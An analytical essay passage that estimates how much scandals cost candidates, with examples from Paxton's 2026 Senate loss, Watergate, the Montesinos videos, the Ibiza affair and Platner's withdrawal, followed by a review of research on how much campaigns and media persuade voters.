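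Most of this was already widely known by 2026. Paxton had won two statewide elections since his legal troubles began (Serrano, 2026, *Talarico hopes to turn Ken Paxton's scandals into victory*). In May he beat the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in the Republican runoff with almost 64 percent of the vote. In November he lost to James Talarico, a Democratic state representative, by 12.1 points.

Every other Republican running statewide lost too, but by less. Mayes Middleton, the candidate for attorney general, lost by 6.4 points, and Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, lost by 6.1. Using Middleton as the baseline, the estimate of Paxton's personal penalty is

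12.1 − 6.4 = 5.7 points of margin,

or about three points of share (he won 43.0 percent and Middleton 45.9).

Most of the voters Paxton lost probably voted for Talarico rather than skipping the Senate race. *Dallas-Fort Worth suburbs may be key to Paxton vs. Talarico* (Birenbaum, 2026) reported in September that some normally reliable Republicans were thinking of doing one or the other. Paxton got about 253,000 fewer votes than Middleton, while Talarico got about 312,000 more than the Democrat who beat Middleton, and more people voted for senator than for attorney general. There weren't many of these lost voters, since Paxton still got 94 percent as many votes as Middleton.

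The swing against the whole party was much larger. Paxton won the attorney general's race by 9.8 points in 2022, so the margin moved 16.2 points against the Republicans in four years, nearly three times Paxton's gap with Middleton. That probably understates the swing, because replacing a scandal-hit candidate should have helped the Republicans hold the office. In the governor's race, where Greg Abbott ran both times, the margin moved 18 points, from a win by 10.9 to a loss by 7.1.

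The swing extended beyond Texas. Murray (2026) reports in *Letter from Texas* that Democrats gained nine seats in the US Senate and at least 45 in the House. The warning signs he lists for Republicans include Trump's low approval ratings, disappointment among young men and Hispanic voters who had backed Trump in 2024, and a war with Iran that had dragged on since February. If Paxton had done as well as Middleton, he would still have lost by more than six points.

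### Other explanations for the gap

Voters might have liked Talarico rather than disliked Paxton. Exit polls cited in *Young Texas voters swung hard to James Talarico in U.S. Senate race* (Serrano, 2026) show that people aged 18 to 29 backed him by 79 percent to 19, two years after favouring the previous Democratic candidate for Senate by only eight points. Most of the other Democrats had no such following. Half of voters knew nothing about the party's statewide candidates before the election, according to *How Texas Democrats pulled off their historic election upset* (Klibanoff, 2026). Their obscurity makes votes for them a good measure of support for the party, but it also means that Paxton had a much better-known opponent than Middleton did.

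A poll taken just after the May runoff gives some reason to think that Talarico's appeal didn't fully explain his lead over Paxton. FOX 4's *Talarico leads Paxton in first post-runoff poll of Senate race* gives each politician's net favourability, the percentage of respondents with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. Talarico was at +7 and Paxton at −19, while an unnamed "Republican candidate running for office" was at +6. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat running for governor, was more popular than Talarico at +16, although 38 percent of respondents didn't know her. She still trailed Abbott by five points, while Talarico led Paxton by three.

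Middleton also led by five points in that poll, so Paxton ran eight points behind both fellow Republicans. In Texas Politics Project's *June Poll Finds a Competitive U.S. Senate race in Texas* (2026), Paxton led by one point and Abbott by seven. The gap therefore existed before most of the general election campaign, so late advertising can't have created it. Texas polls were badly wrong about the size of Talarico's win, but an error that affected two races equally would not change the gap between them.

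Money is an unlikely explanation. Talarico raised more than $146 million, but groups backed by Elon Musk spent over $200 million supporting Paxton, and Talarico also faced AI-made attack ads. The outside money may even have hidden part of the damage from Paxton's record, if a candidate with a cleaner one would have needed less help.

Incumbency doesn't explain much either. The four Republicans defending state executive offices lost by an average of 5.7 points, and the three seeking one for the first time lost by an average of 6.0. It also isn't obvious that voters were reacting to Paxton's hard-right politics, since Middleton had campaigned as "MAGA Mayes".

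I find it more troubling that all of these baselines are state offices, because a voter who wanted to punish Trump had more reason to do it in a Senate race. Something like this may have happened in 2018, another poor year for Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz won re-election in Texas by only 2.6 points, while Abbott won by 13.3. Cruz had no scandal comparable to Paxton's, but the same-ballot method would give him a "penalty" of almost 11 points.

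Comparing Paxton with another Republican in the same Senate race avoids this problem. Before the runoff, pollsters asked the same people how they would vote if the Republican candidate were Cornyn and if he were Paxton. In January, Emerson College Polling's *Cornyn outperforms Paxton in hypothetical head-to-head Senate matchups* showed Cornyn three points ahead of Talarico and Paxton level with him. In March, *New General Election Poll in Texas Finds No Difference in Electability* (Jensen, 2026) showed Cornyn trailing Talarico by one point and Paxton trailing him by two. Across ten polls that tested both men, Cornyn did better than Paxton by an average of only 1.7 points.

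That figure is probably too low, because Cornyn had problems of his own. Jensen, who works for a Democratic polling firm, found that Cornyn was even less popular than Paxton and that a quarter of Trump's voters would not commit to Cornyn. Some of those voters were presumably Paxton supporters in a bitter primary who might have backed Cornyn by November. The Democrats had also barely begun to campaign on Paxton's record.

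A personal penalty of about six points of margin is still a reasonable guess, though two or eight would not surprise me. The estimate would be too low if Paxton had kept many Republicans at home. *How Texas turned against Ken Paxton* (Radcliffe, 2026) quotes a podcast in which Cruz said that evangelical Christians "didn't show up with the same numbers and fervor" as before. But the Republican vote for attorney general rose by about 225,000 between 2022 and 2026, while the Democratic vote rose by 1.6 million. Some Republicans may well have stayed at home, but the party lost mainly because the Democrats gained so many more votes.

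### Paxton's smaller gap in 2022

When Paxton ran for re-election in 2022, he was under indictment and his former aides' accusations were public. Yet his margin was only 1.1 points smaller than Abbott's. The table shows how many points his margin trailed those of other Republicans on the ballot in each year.

| Republican candidate for | Gap in 2022 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | 1.1 | 5.0 |
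| Lieutenant governor | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Agriculture commissioner | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Land commissioner | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Comptroller | 5.7 | 6.9 |

The size of the 2022 gap depends heavily on the baseline. Comparing Paxton with Lieutenant Governor Patrick suggests that his scandals lost him almost no votes, while comparing him with the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, suggests a penalty nearly as large as the one in 2026. Patrick and Governor Abbott were prominent and strongly disliked by many Democrats, and they may have had personal penalties of their own. Using several baselines is therefore safer than choosing one.

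The gap grew on every comparison, from an average of about three points to between six and seven. If a scandal lost a candidate the same number of votes in every climate, the gap should have stayed about the same. Its growth fits the idea that the climate changes how much a scandal matters, and that Republicans who had overlooked Paxton's record in a good year for their party were less willing to do so in a bad one. But two elections can't separate this explanation from others, because by 2026 voters also had more to hold against him, after the impeachment and the divorce, and he was running for a more prominent office against a stronger opponent.

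### When a penalty changes the winner

Let *M* be the margin by which a candidate would have won without the scandal, and *P* the penalty, also in points of margin. The candidate's actual margin is

*M* − *P*.

The scandal changes the winner only if *M* is above zero and *P* is larger than *M*. Suppose *P* is six points. A Republican who would otherwise have won Texas by four points loses by two because of the scandal. If he would have lost by six anyway, he loses by 12, and the scandal does not change who wins the seat.

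Nobody can observe *M*, but the rule implies that a scandal changed the result for a losing candidate only if the penalty was larger than the margin of defeat. Paxton's penalty would have had to exceed 12.1 points, about twice the estimate from the attorney general's race. Even the average penalty in the US House, about eight points of margin if every lost vote goes to the opponent, would not have been enough. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton’s Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico*, writes that Paxton helped give the Democrats their first win in decades. Paxton made that win bigger, but they would probably have beaten almost any Republican.

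A favourable climate can also help a candidate win despite a scandal. In October 2025, a month before Virginia's elections, *National Review* published text messages that Jay Jones, the Democratic candidate for attorney general, had sent to a Republican legislator in 2022. In them he imagined shooting the Republican speaker of the state House. Jones apologised and stayed in the race. He won by almost seven points. Abigail Spanberger, the Democratic candidate for governor, won by about 15, and the party's candidate for lieutenant governor won by between 11 and 12.

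Jones therefore ran about five points behind one running mate and between eight and nine behind the other. Part of the gap may be due to his opponent, Jason Miyares, who was the only one of the three Republicans defending the office he held. But early voting had begun two weeks before the messages came out, and people who had already voted could not respond to them. With a five-point penalty, Jones would have lost in a close year, but Democrats were doing well enough in Virginia in 2025 for him to win anyway.

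Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina in 2024, had no such cushion. That September, CNN reported that years earlier he had called himself a "black NAZI" and defended slavery on a pornographic website's message board. Robinson denied writing the posts. He lost to Josh Stein by 14.8 points on the day Trump carried the state by 3.2.

Whether Robinson's unpopularity lost Republicans the governorship depends on which other Republicans he is compared with. He ran 18 points behind Trump, and a Republican who had matched Trump would have won. But the Republican candidates for lieutenant governor and attorney general also lost, by about two and three points respectively, and a candidate for governor who did only as well as them would have narrowly lost.

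The message-board posts are even harder to blame for the result. Stein was already comfortably ahead in most polls when CNN published its report, and voters had known for years about Robinson's inflammatory remarks on gay people, women and abortion. The same-ballot gap measures everything voters held against him, so the posts account for only part of it. The posts alone would have changed the winner only if they had moved the margin nearly 15 points against him in under seven weeks.

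## How leaks force leaders out between elections

Politicians can lose office without losing an election. Prime ministers need the support of their party and coalition partners, presidents need enough legislators to survive impeachment, and candidates need money and endorsements. Politicians whose allies desert them may have to go within days, whatever their voters think.

An ally who is sure of the leader's guilt may have good reason to keep quiet. Her career may be over if she turns on him alone and he survives, but she is safe if enough others join her to bring him down. She has to guess what the others will do, and a disclosure can change her guess even if she learns nothing new about him from it.

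Let *q* be the chance that enough others will act, *g* what she gains if he falls, and *l* what she loses if she rebels and he survives. She rebels only if *qg* is greater than (1 − *q*)*l*, or

*q* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If she would lose three times as much from a failed revolt as she would gain from a successful one, she needs to be more than 75 percent sure that the others will join.

Suppose a leader has five senior colleagues and will fall if four of them rebel. All five have privately seen proof that he took a bribe, but each thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that any particular colleague has seen it. Each needs at least three of the other four to join her. Even if everyone who had seen the proof were willing to rebel, she would put the chance of that at

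4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.48.

That is well short of 0.75, so all five stay loyal to a man they all know to be guilty.

Now suppose the evening news shows the proof. It becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The colleagues no longer have to wonder who has seen it, and none of them can pretend not to have. But they still have to guess how the others will react. If each expects the rest to stand by the leader, they will all stand by him. The political climate affects their guesses, because they are more likely to expect a revolt when the leader is unpopular and has an acceptable successor.

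### Watergate

In June 1972, burglars working for Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, tried to link the White House to the burglary, but few people found the charge compelling, according to the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Gavel-to-Gavel*. Nixon won 49 of the 50 states that November.

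Nixon's approval rating fell from 68 percent in January 1973 to 48 percent in April, when two of his closest aides resigned, and 31 percent in early August (Kohut 2014, *How the Watergate crisis eroded public support for Richard Nixon*). By then a Senate committee had spent weeks questioning witnesses on live television, and 71 percent of Americans said they had watched. Nixon also faced rising inflation and, by early 1974, queues for petrol in many parts of the country, as Gallup points out.

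Nixon stayed in office for another year after his approval dropped 37 points in seven months. His approval dropped only seven more points during that year, but the share of Americans who wanted him out of office kept rising in polls Kohut cites.

| Date of poll | What had recently happened | Wanted Nixon removed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1973 | Televised hearings had begun | 19% |
| August 1973 | Witnesses had testified for weeks | 26% |
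| November 1973 | Nixon had ordered the special prosecutor's dismissal | 38% |
| June 1974 | Nixon had released edited transcripts of his tapes | 44% |
| Early August 1974 | A House committee had backed impeachment | 57% |

The sociologists Gladys and Kurt Lang concluded that Congress, rather than the press, turned the public against Nixon. They are quoted in The New Republic's *How Richard Nixon Lost the Battle for Public Opinion* as saying that the hearings did little to change beliefs about his guilt but made impeachment more acceptable once clear proof emerged. Monmouth University also stresses that the public followed congressional leaders. The timing fits, since a majority supported removal only after the House Judiciary Committee had voted. But legislators and voters were following the same court rulings and testimony, so the order of events doesn't prove that one group led the other.

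Republican legislators stood by Nixon longest. On 27 July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment by 27 votes to 11, with only six of its 17 Republicans in favour. Removing Nixon would take 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats held fewer than 60 seats, so he could stay in office if his party stayed loyal.

On 5 August, under orders from the Supreme Court, the White House released the transcript of a conversation recorded six days after the burglary. In it, Nixon approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to call off its investigation. The Republicans who had opposed impeachment in committee said they would now vote for it. Two days later Senator Barry Goldwater and the party's leaders in Congress told Nixon he could count on only about 15 senators. He needed 34 to avoid removal, and he announced his resignation the next evening.

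The tape seems to have changed Republican legislators' minds far more than the public's, since most of the interviews for the last poll in the table took place before the transcript came out. Without the tape, the House would probably still have impeached Nixon, but he might well have kept enough support in the Senate to avoid conviction.

It is harder to say whether the tape would have forced out a more popular president. Investigators obtained it only after a long fight in Congress and the courts, and Nixon's opponents controlled both chambers. In NPR's *What does it mean if political scandals matter less?*, the Republican strategist Kevin Madden said that it "could have been a much different outcome" if Nixon had had a Fox News or many supporters on social media. Friendly broadcasters might have helped him in 1973, when the case rested largely on the word of former aides. They would have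 had more trouble defending him against a recording of his own voice, which had just lost him the support of the Republicans who had defended him on the committee.

### The Montesinos videos

Alberto Fujimori won a third term as president of Peru in May 2000, in an election that many people believed he had rigged. Vladimiro Montesinos, his secret-police chief, had been bribing politicians, judges and media owners for years. He kept receipts and filmed many of the meetings so that he could ruin anyone who turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what Montesinos paid for each kind of support.

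Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides, which gave the party 63 seats, two more than it needed for a majority. He paid another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He spent less than $300,000 a month on buying the majority and more than $3 million a month on television channels, including $1.5 million for the most popular one.

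Montesinos may have had to pay television owners more than politicians because the owners were richer, although many were deep in debt, which should have made them cheaper to bribe. McMillan and Zoido prefer two other explanations. First, Montesinos needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him, but he needed only some of the politicians and judges and could approach another if one asked too much. Second, television could turn a suspicion into common knowledge, which would help citizens protest together just as it helps colleagues rebel together. Both explanations fit the prices, but the prices can't show how much each mattered.

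On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a video at a press conference that showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to join Fujimori's side. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down. Channel N, a small cable station that he had never bribed, showed the video repeatedly. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, but the bribed channels soon broadcast the video too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that the owners thought the story was too widely known to ignore. Kouri may have spread the news further by going on television to say that the money was a personal loan.

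Two days after the press conference, Fujimori announced new elections and said he would not stand. Members of his bloc deserted him over the following weeks. Three defections were enough to end the majority that Montesinos had bought, and every congressman he had paid now had reason to fear another tape. By mid-November, the opposition controlled Congress. Fujimori flew to Asia and faxed his resignation from Japan, but Congress refused to accept it and dismissed him as morally unfit.

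Fujimori had survived damaging reports before. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his government salary. The government stripped the channel's owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship, and a friendly judge handed the station to shareholders loyal to Montesinos. People demonstrated in Lima, but the government stayed in power.

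The Kouri video was much better proof than a tax return. Without it, Fujimori, who had just begun a five-year term, would probably not have fallen that autumn. But he was also weaker than he had been in 1997, because his election was disputed and he had only two seats more than he needed for a majority. An equally clear video might have failed in 1997 if the government had managed to silence the first channel that showed it.

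### The Ibiza affair

A video brought down Austria's government in 2019. On 17 May two German news organisations published secret footage of Heinz-Christian Strache, the vice-chancellor and leader of the far-right Freedom Party. In the footage, filmed in a villa on Ibiza in July 2017, before his party entered government, he offered public contracts to a woman posing as a Russian oligarch's niece, in return for help with his election campaign. Strache and the party's parliamentary leader, Johann Gudenus, resigned the next day. That evening the chancellor, Sebastian Kurz of the conservative People's Party, called an early election. The Week's *Austria’s ‘Ibiza scandal’, explained* quotes a count of 26 hours from publication to the government's collapse.

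Strache could hardly have stayed after the video, but Kurz could have kept the coalition together under a new vice-chancellor. Instead he insisted that the interior minister, Herbert Kickl, go as well, and almost all the other Freedom Party ministers resigned in solidarity. Kurz had his own reasons to want to end the coalition, since his partners' racist remarks had embarrassed him for months and his party was well ahead in the polls. If he had expected to lose an election, he might have settled for Strache's resignation.

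Kurz's gamble nearly went wrong when the Freedom Party joined the left in a no-confidence vote on 27 May and removed him (DW, *Austria's Kurz ousted in no-confidence vote*, 2019). But he won the election that September and was chancellor again by January.

The Freedom Party's voters were slower to react than its coalition partner. In the European Parliament election nine days after the video appeared, the party won 17.2 percent, only 2.5 points less than in 2014, according to openDemocracy. Strache received 44,751 personal votes, enough for a seat. In September's national election, the party fell to 16 percent, from 26 percent in 2017. By then voters had also read reports about Strache's expenses, so the Ibiza video probably did not cause the whole ten-point drop.

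In 2024 the Freedom Party, now led by Kickl, came first in a national parliamentary election for the first time, with 29 percent of the vote. Many Austrians were angry about inflation, immigration and pandemic rules, and the People's Party had had a corruption scandal of its own. Prosecutors investigating the aftermath of the Ibiza affair had found messages that led them to Kurz's circle. In October 2021 his new coalition partners, the Greens, demanded his replacement, and he resigned while denying wrongdoing. The Ibiza video had ended Strache's career in government, but it did no lasting damage to his party's vote. After the 2024 election, three other parties formed a government without the Freedom Party.

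### Platner's withdrawal

Graham Platner's allies stood by him through several disclosures before a new one made them withdraw their support. Reports about his tattoo and Reddit posts came out in October 2025. His main rival for the Democratic nomination in Maine, Governor Janet Mills, ran advertisements about them in March 2026, but by April some polls had her more than 30 points behind. When she dropped out on 30 April, leading Maine Democrats endorsed Platner within minutes (Bangor Daily News, 2026), and a fundraising group linked to Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, soon backed him too. Reports that he had sent women explicit messages while married followed in May. He still won the primary on 9 June. An early count gave him 72 percent and Mills, whose name was still on the ballot, 19 percent (Q96.1, a local radio station, 2026).

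On 6 July *Politico* reported that a former girlfriend, Jenny Racicot, accused Platner of entering her home drunk in 2021 and sexually assaulting her. He denied it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Democrats begin pulling Platner endorsements after Maine candidate faces sexual assault allegation* (2026) describes what followed that day. Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, head of the Senate Democrats' campaign committee, told him to withdraw, and the committee said it would spend nothing on the race if he stayed. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ruben Gallego and Representative Ro Khanna withdrew their endorsements.

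Two days later Platner announced that he was leaving the race. He said the allegation was not the reason, and blamed "the structures that are being taken away from us", according to NPR's *Graham Platner drops his bid for Senate* (2026).

Racicot's accusation was testimony rather than a leaked recording, so colleagues who wanted to keep Platner could have said they believed his denial. That became harder as prominent Democrats rushed to abandon him publicly. Each one made it safer for others to follow, and the loss of the committee's money made his campaign look hopeless. Some voters were more willing to put up with him. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a Democratic business owner who wanted Platner to leave the race but would vote for "a comatose Democrat" before Susan Collins, the Republican senator.

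The new accusation best explains why his allies' behaviour changed. Only four weeks separated the primary from the *Politico* report, too little time for party loyalty or the national mood to change much. The accusation was also far more serious than an offensive post or an explicit message.

The timing made it easier for Democrats to act on the accusation. Under Maine law they could choose another nominee if Platner withdrew by 13 July, so they could drop him without conceding the seat. Jessica Taylor, an election analyst, told NPR that almost any Democrat with less baggage would have a better chance against Collins. If the accusation had come out in October, the party would have had to choose between defending him and probably losing the race for a seat it needed for a Senate majority. Some of those who deserted him in July might then have kept quiet.

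Maine Democrats nominated Troy Jackson, a logger and former president of the state Senate, at a convention where 566 of 571 delegates voted for him, according to NPR's *Democrats in Maine formally nominate Troy Jackson* (2026). In November he beat Susan Collins by 5.7 points. Hurowitz and Campbell (2026), in *Troy Jackson Ousts Susan Collins in Maine*, attribute her defeat to the unpopularity of the Republican Party, which lost both chambers of Congress that night.

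Replacing Platner may have decided the race. Scandals in the US House reduce a candidate's margin by about eight points on average. If Platner would otherwise have done as well as Jackson, who won by 5.7 points, a drop of that size would have made him lose by 2.3. This estimate is rough, because Platner might have attracted voters whom Jackson didn't, and an accusation of rape might have hurt him more than the average scandal.

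### The leaders who stayed

These four cases are famous because someone was forced out, which makes disclosures look more powerful than they are. Suppose serious evidence of wrongdoing comes out against 100 leaders and ten of them lose office. A historian who studies only those ten will find damaging evidence every time, and may never notice the 90 who stayed in office. Even in the United States, where candidates often have scandals, Platner's was only the 28th replacement of a Senate nominee since 1918, according to Ballotpedia's *Collins and Jackson to face off* (2026). That count includes nominees who died, such as Paul Wellstone in 2002.

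Some leaders have survived recordings about as damaging as those that ended other careers. In September 2006 Hungarian radio broadcast a tape of the prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, telling his party's legislators that they had lied "morning, noon and night" about the economy. Rioters attacked the state television building, but his coalition backed him in a confidence vote three weeks later, and he stayed in office until 2009. In 2017 Brazilians heard a recording in which President Michel Temer seemed to approve of payments to keep a jailed politician quiet. He denied wrongdoing. His approval rating fell to about 5 percent, far below Nixon's, but the lower house refused to let the Supreme Court try him, and he finished his term. Both recordings were widely known, but the allies who could have removed these men evidently thought they would lose more by removing them than by keeping them.

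After the Access Hollywood tape came out, a number of Republican senators and representatives called on Donald Trump to give up the nomination. But he refused, most of his voters stuck with him, and early voting had already begun in some states. Within days several of these Republicans, including Senators John Thune and Deb Fischer, said they would vote for him after all.

The choice of successor also helps to explain why some politicians survive. Al Franken, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, announced his resignation in December 2017 after fellow Democrats demanded it over allegations of sexual misconduct. The party risked little because a Democratic governor would choose his replacement. In 2019 Democrats also called on Ralph Northam, their governor of Virginia, to resign. He refused, and the party had much less reason to force him out. Two women had accused the Democrat next in line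 of sexual assault, which he denied, the Democrat after him had admitted to wearing blackface, and the next in line after them was a Republican.

Leaders also fall without any disclosure. Liz Truss resigned as British prime minister in October 2022, after 45 days in office, because her tax plans had alarmed financial markets and her own MPs had lost confidence in her. If a leader is already that weak when a scandal breaks, people may attribute to the scandal a fall that would have happened anyway.

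Rottinghaus's dataset of American scandals is a better guide than a handful of famous resignations because it includes the politicians who survived. But it can't include allegations that never became scandals, so it probably still overstates how dangerous disclosures are to politicians.

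## What sustained information campaigns do to opinion

A disclosure usually breaks once, but a party, a television channel or a foreign government can repeat a message for months or years. If repetition works, an information campaign could move more votes than most scandals do. It could also shape how voters react to a later scandal, by teaching them whom to distrust. Researchers have measured the effect on votes many times, but they have hardly measured the effect on reactions to scandals.

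### The persuasion rate

A message can look feeble because few people received it, or because most of those who did already agreed with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on voters, consumers, donors and investors, correct for both problems with the *persuasion rate*. This is the share of people reached by a message who change their behaviour, among those not already behaving that way. If a campaign targets group *T* and leaves group *C* alone, the rate in percent is

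*f* = 100 × (*y_T* − *y_C*) / [(*e_T* − *e_C*) × (1 − *y_0*)],

where *y* is the share of each group that does what the message asks, *e* is the share that received the message, and *y_0* is the share that would have done it without any message.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that urges people to vote and raises turnout by one percentage point. That sounds poor. But suppose only 10 percent of the targeted group received the letter, nobody in the control group did, and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway. The rate is then

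100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 percent,

so the letter brought out half of the non-voters who got it.

The same arithmetic can convert a persuasion rate into an effect on an election. If a message with a persuasion rate of 10 percent reaches one voter in twenty, and half of those voters are already convinced, it changes 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025 of the vote, or a quarter of a percentage point.

| Message | Change in vote share or stated support | Extra people reached | Persuasion rate |
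|---|---|---|---|
| Free *Washington Post* subscriptions, Virginia, 2005 | +11.2 points for the Democrat | 94% | About 20% |
| Fox News on local cable, US, 2000 | +0.4 points for Republicans | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Independent channel NTV, Russia, 1999 | +6.3 points for anti-Putin parties | 47% | 7.7% |
| *Denver Post* endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | +3.1 points for Gore | 100% (assumed) | 6.5% |

The *Post* subscriptions had 28 times the effect of Fox News on votes, but less than twice the persuasion rate. Most of the difference was reach. (The first three rates come from a version of the formula that allows for people who would otherwise not have voted, so the other columns won't reproduce them exactly.)

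These rates are rough. The formula assumes that exposure is random, and *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that it often overstates how many people a message persuaded. The *Post* figure also relies on about 1,000 people reporting their own votes. The subscriptions had no clear effect on what these people knew or thought about politics, so such a large change in votes is a little suspicious.

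### Canvassers and advertisements

Direct contact from campaigns seems to persuade almost nobody in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and found an average effect on candidate choice of zero. Few of those experiments had measured the effect of personal conversations precisely, so Kalla and Broockman ran nine more in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, and again found an average effect of zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, but they had less evidence about those.

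Some campaigns persuaded people months before an election, when researchers measured opinions immediately after contact. The effect had usually faded by election day, and the same message delivered in the last weeks had no effect even when measured immediately. Kalla and Broockman think that by then voters have heard all the information they care to keep, and that party loyalty otherwise decides their vote. In primaries and referendums, where voters have no party label to guide them, campaign contact did change votes.

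Kalla and Broockman (2017) found one exception in general elections that matters for disclosures. Campaigns could win votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and his opponents worked hard to find the voters who would mind. In one state, they report, Working America used early experiments to identify persuadable voters and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by choosing its targets from polls and intuition. Damaging news about a candidate may likewise sway a minority of voters who didn't already know it and care about it. An average over the whole electorate would mostly hide this effect.

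Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, looked for hidden differences in the effects of political advertisements and found few. During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people, testing 49 real advertisements soon after they came out. Some participants watched the political advertisements, and others watched a car insurance commercial. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the second figure was too small to distinguish from chance. Attack advertisements had about the same effect as positive ones. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in closely fought states and safe ones.

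The participants were shown the advertisements, so this result can't be explained by people not reading them, as it could be with leaflets. The result is also some evidence against the idea that party loyalty filters what voters hear. But most of the advertisements repeated things that people already knew about two very famous candidates, so the effect was close to zero for everyone, and any filtering would have been hard to detect.

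The evidence also doesn't imply that a party could stop campaigning without losing votes. Each field experiment tests the effect of adding a little contact to a race in which both sides already advertise and reporters cover the candidates daily. If one side went silent for a year, its opponent's version of events might go unanswered, and no experiment has tested the effect of such a silence.

### Russian accounts in 2016

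During the 2016 US election, employees of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on social media. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied 1,496 Americans who had answered surveys during the campaign and shared their Twitter account names (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, 2023). The researchers worked out which posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in each person's feed, and compared this exposure with changes in attitudes and voting.

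One percent of the Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many as Democrats and independents. On a typical day in the last month of the campaign, users were exposed to about four of these posts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions, polarisation or votes.

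The persuasion formula predicts this. The people most exposed were strong Republicans, nearly all of whom would have voted for Donald Trump anyway, so 1 − *y_0* was close to zero.

The study is good evidence against a large effect of the Twitter posts, but it leaves several possibilities open. It did not assign exposure at random. The most heavily exposed one percent of the sample is only about 15 people, too few to show whether the posts changed them. The full sample is also too small to detect a shift as small as Trump's winning margins in the three decisive states. The study had no data from Facebook or Instagram, where the company was also active, and it did not cover the hacked Democratic emails, which reached far more people through the ordinary news.

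### Partisan television

Television has been more effective than leaflets at persuading people, probably because people choose to watch it for hours every week. Fox News, a conservative American channel, launched in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared towns that had the channel by 2000 with towns that did not, 9,256 in all. After adjusting for differences in population and cable systems, they found that the two groups had voted alike before Fox arrived. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it.

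That is a small change, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. The persuasion rate is much less certain than the change in votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate it at 3 to 28 percent, depending on how much someone had to watch to count as a viewer.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used channel numbers to study how watching Fox News affects voting. Stations with lower numbers get more viewers because people flicking through channels tend to stop early, and cable companies had assigned the numbers for reasons that had little to do with local politics. The paper estimated that where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher.

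They then built a model of how viewers choose channels and how their opinions change as they watch. In the model, removing Fox from cable television would have cut the Republican presidential vote by about half a point in 2000, 3.6 points in 2004 and 6.3 points in 2008. The 2008 figure is larger than the share of the vote that a US House member loses on average after a scandal. But it is the least certain of the three, because the model extrapolates from a natural experiment involving a few minutes of viewing to a country without Fox. Fox's viewers might have found another conservative source.

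### Following social media creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment that more closely matched how young Americans now get their news. For *How social media creators shape mass politics*, they recruited 4,716 people aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five left-leaning creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some creators mostly discussed politics, while others posted about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally mentioned politics. A comparison group followed creators who almost never discussed politics.

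Recommendations alone had little effect on what people watched, so the researchers offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed on the creators' videos. These participants watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Their policy views moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations relative to people who followed non-political creators. They also directed about ten percentage points more of the study's donations to liberal causes than to conservative ones. Those assigned the mainly political creators became several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris, but the videos did not change whether participants voted.

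Part of the gap arose because the comparison group moved right. The quizzes made everyone use social media about 10 percent more, and Chmel and colleagues suspect that the extra time exposed them to conservative posts, which were popular that autumn. The reach was also unrealistic because participants were paid, although people who choose to follow a creator may trust that person more than the paid participants did.

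Trust may explain why creators outdid ordinary campaign messages. Participants rated the mostly non-political creators as more trustworthy, and those creators probably persuaded more people per political video. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a similar pattern in newspaper endorsements. The *Denver Post*'s unexpected endorsement of Gore in 2000 had a persuasion rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for the *New York Times*'s predictable one.

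### Campaigns that prepare the ground

The strongest argument for taking information campaigns seriously is that they may create the political climate in which voters later judge a disclosure. An experiment that measures only the votes a campaign changes directly would miss this effect.

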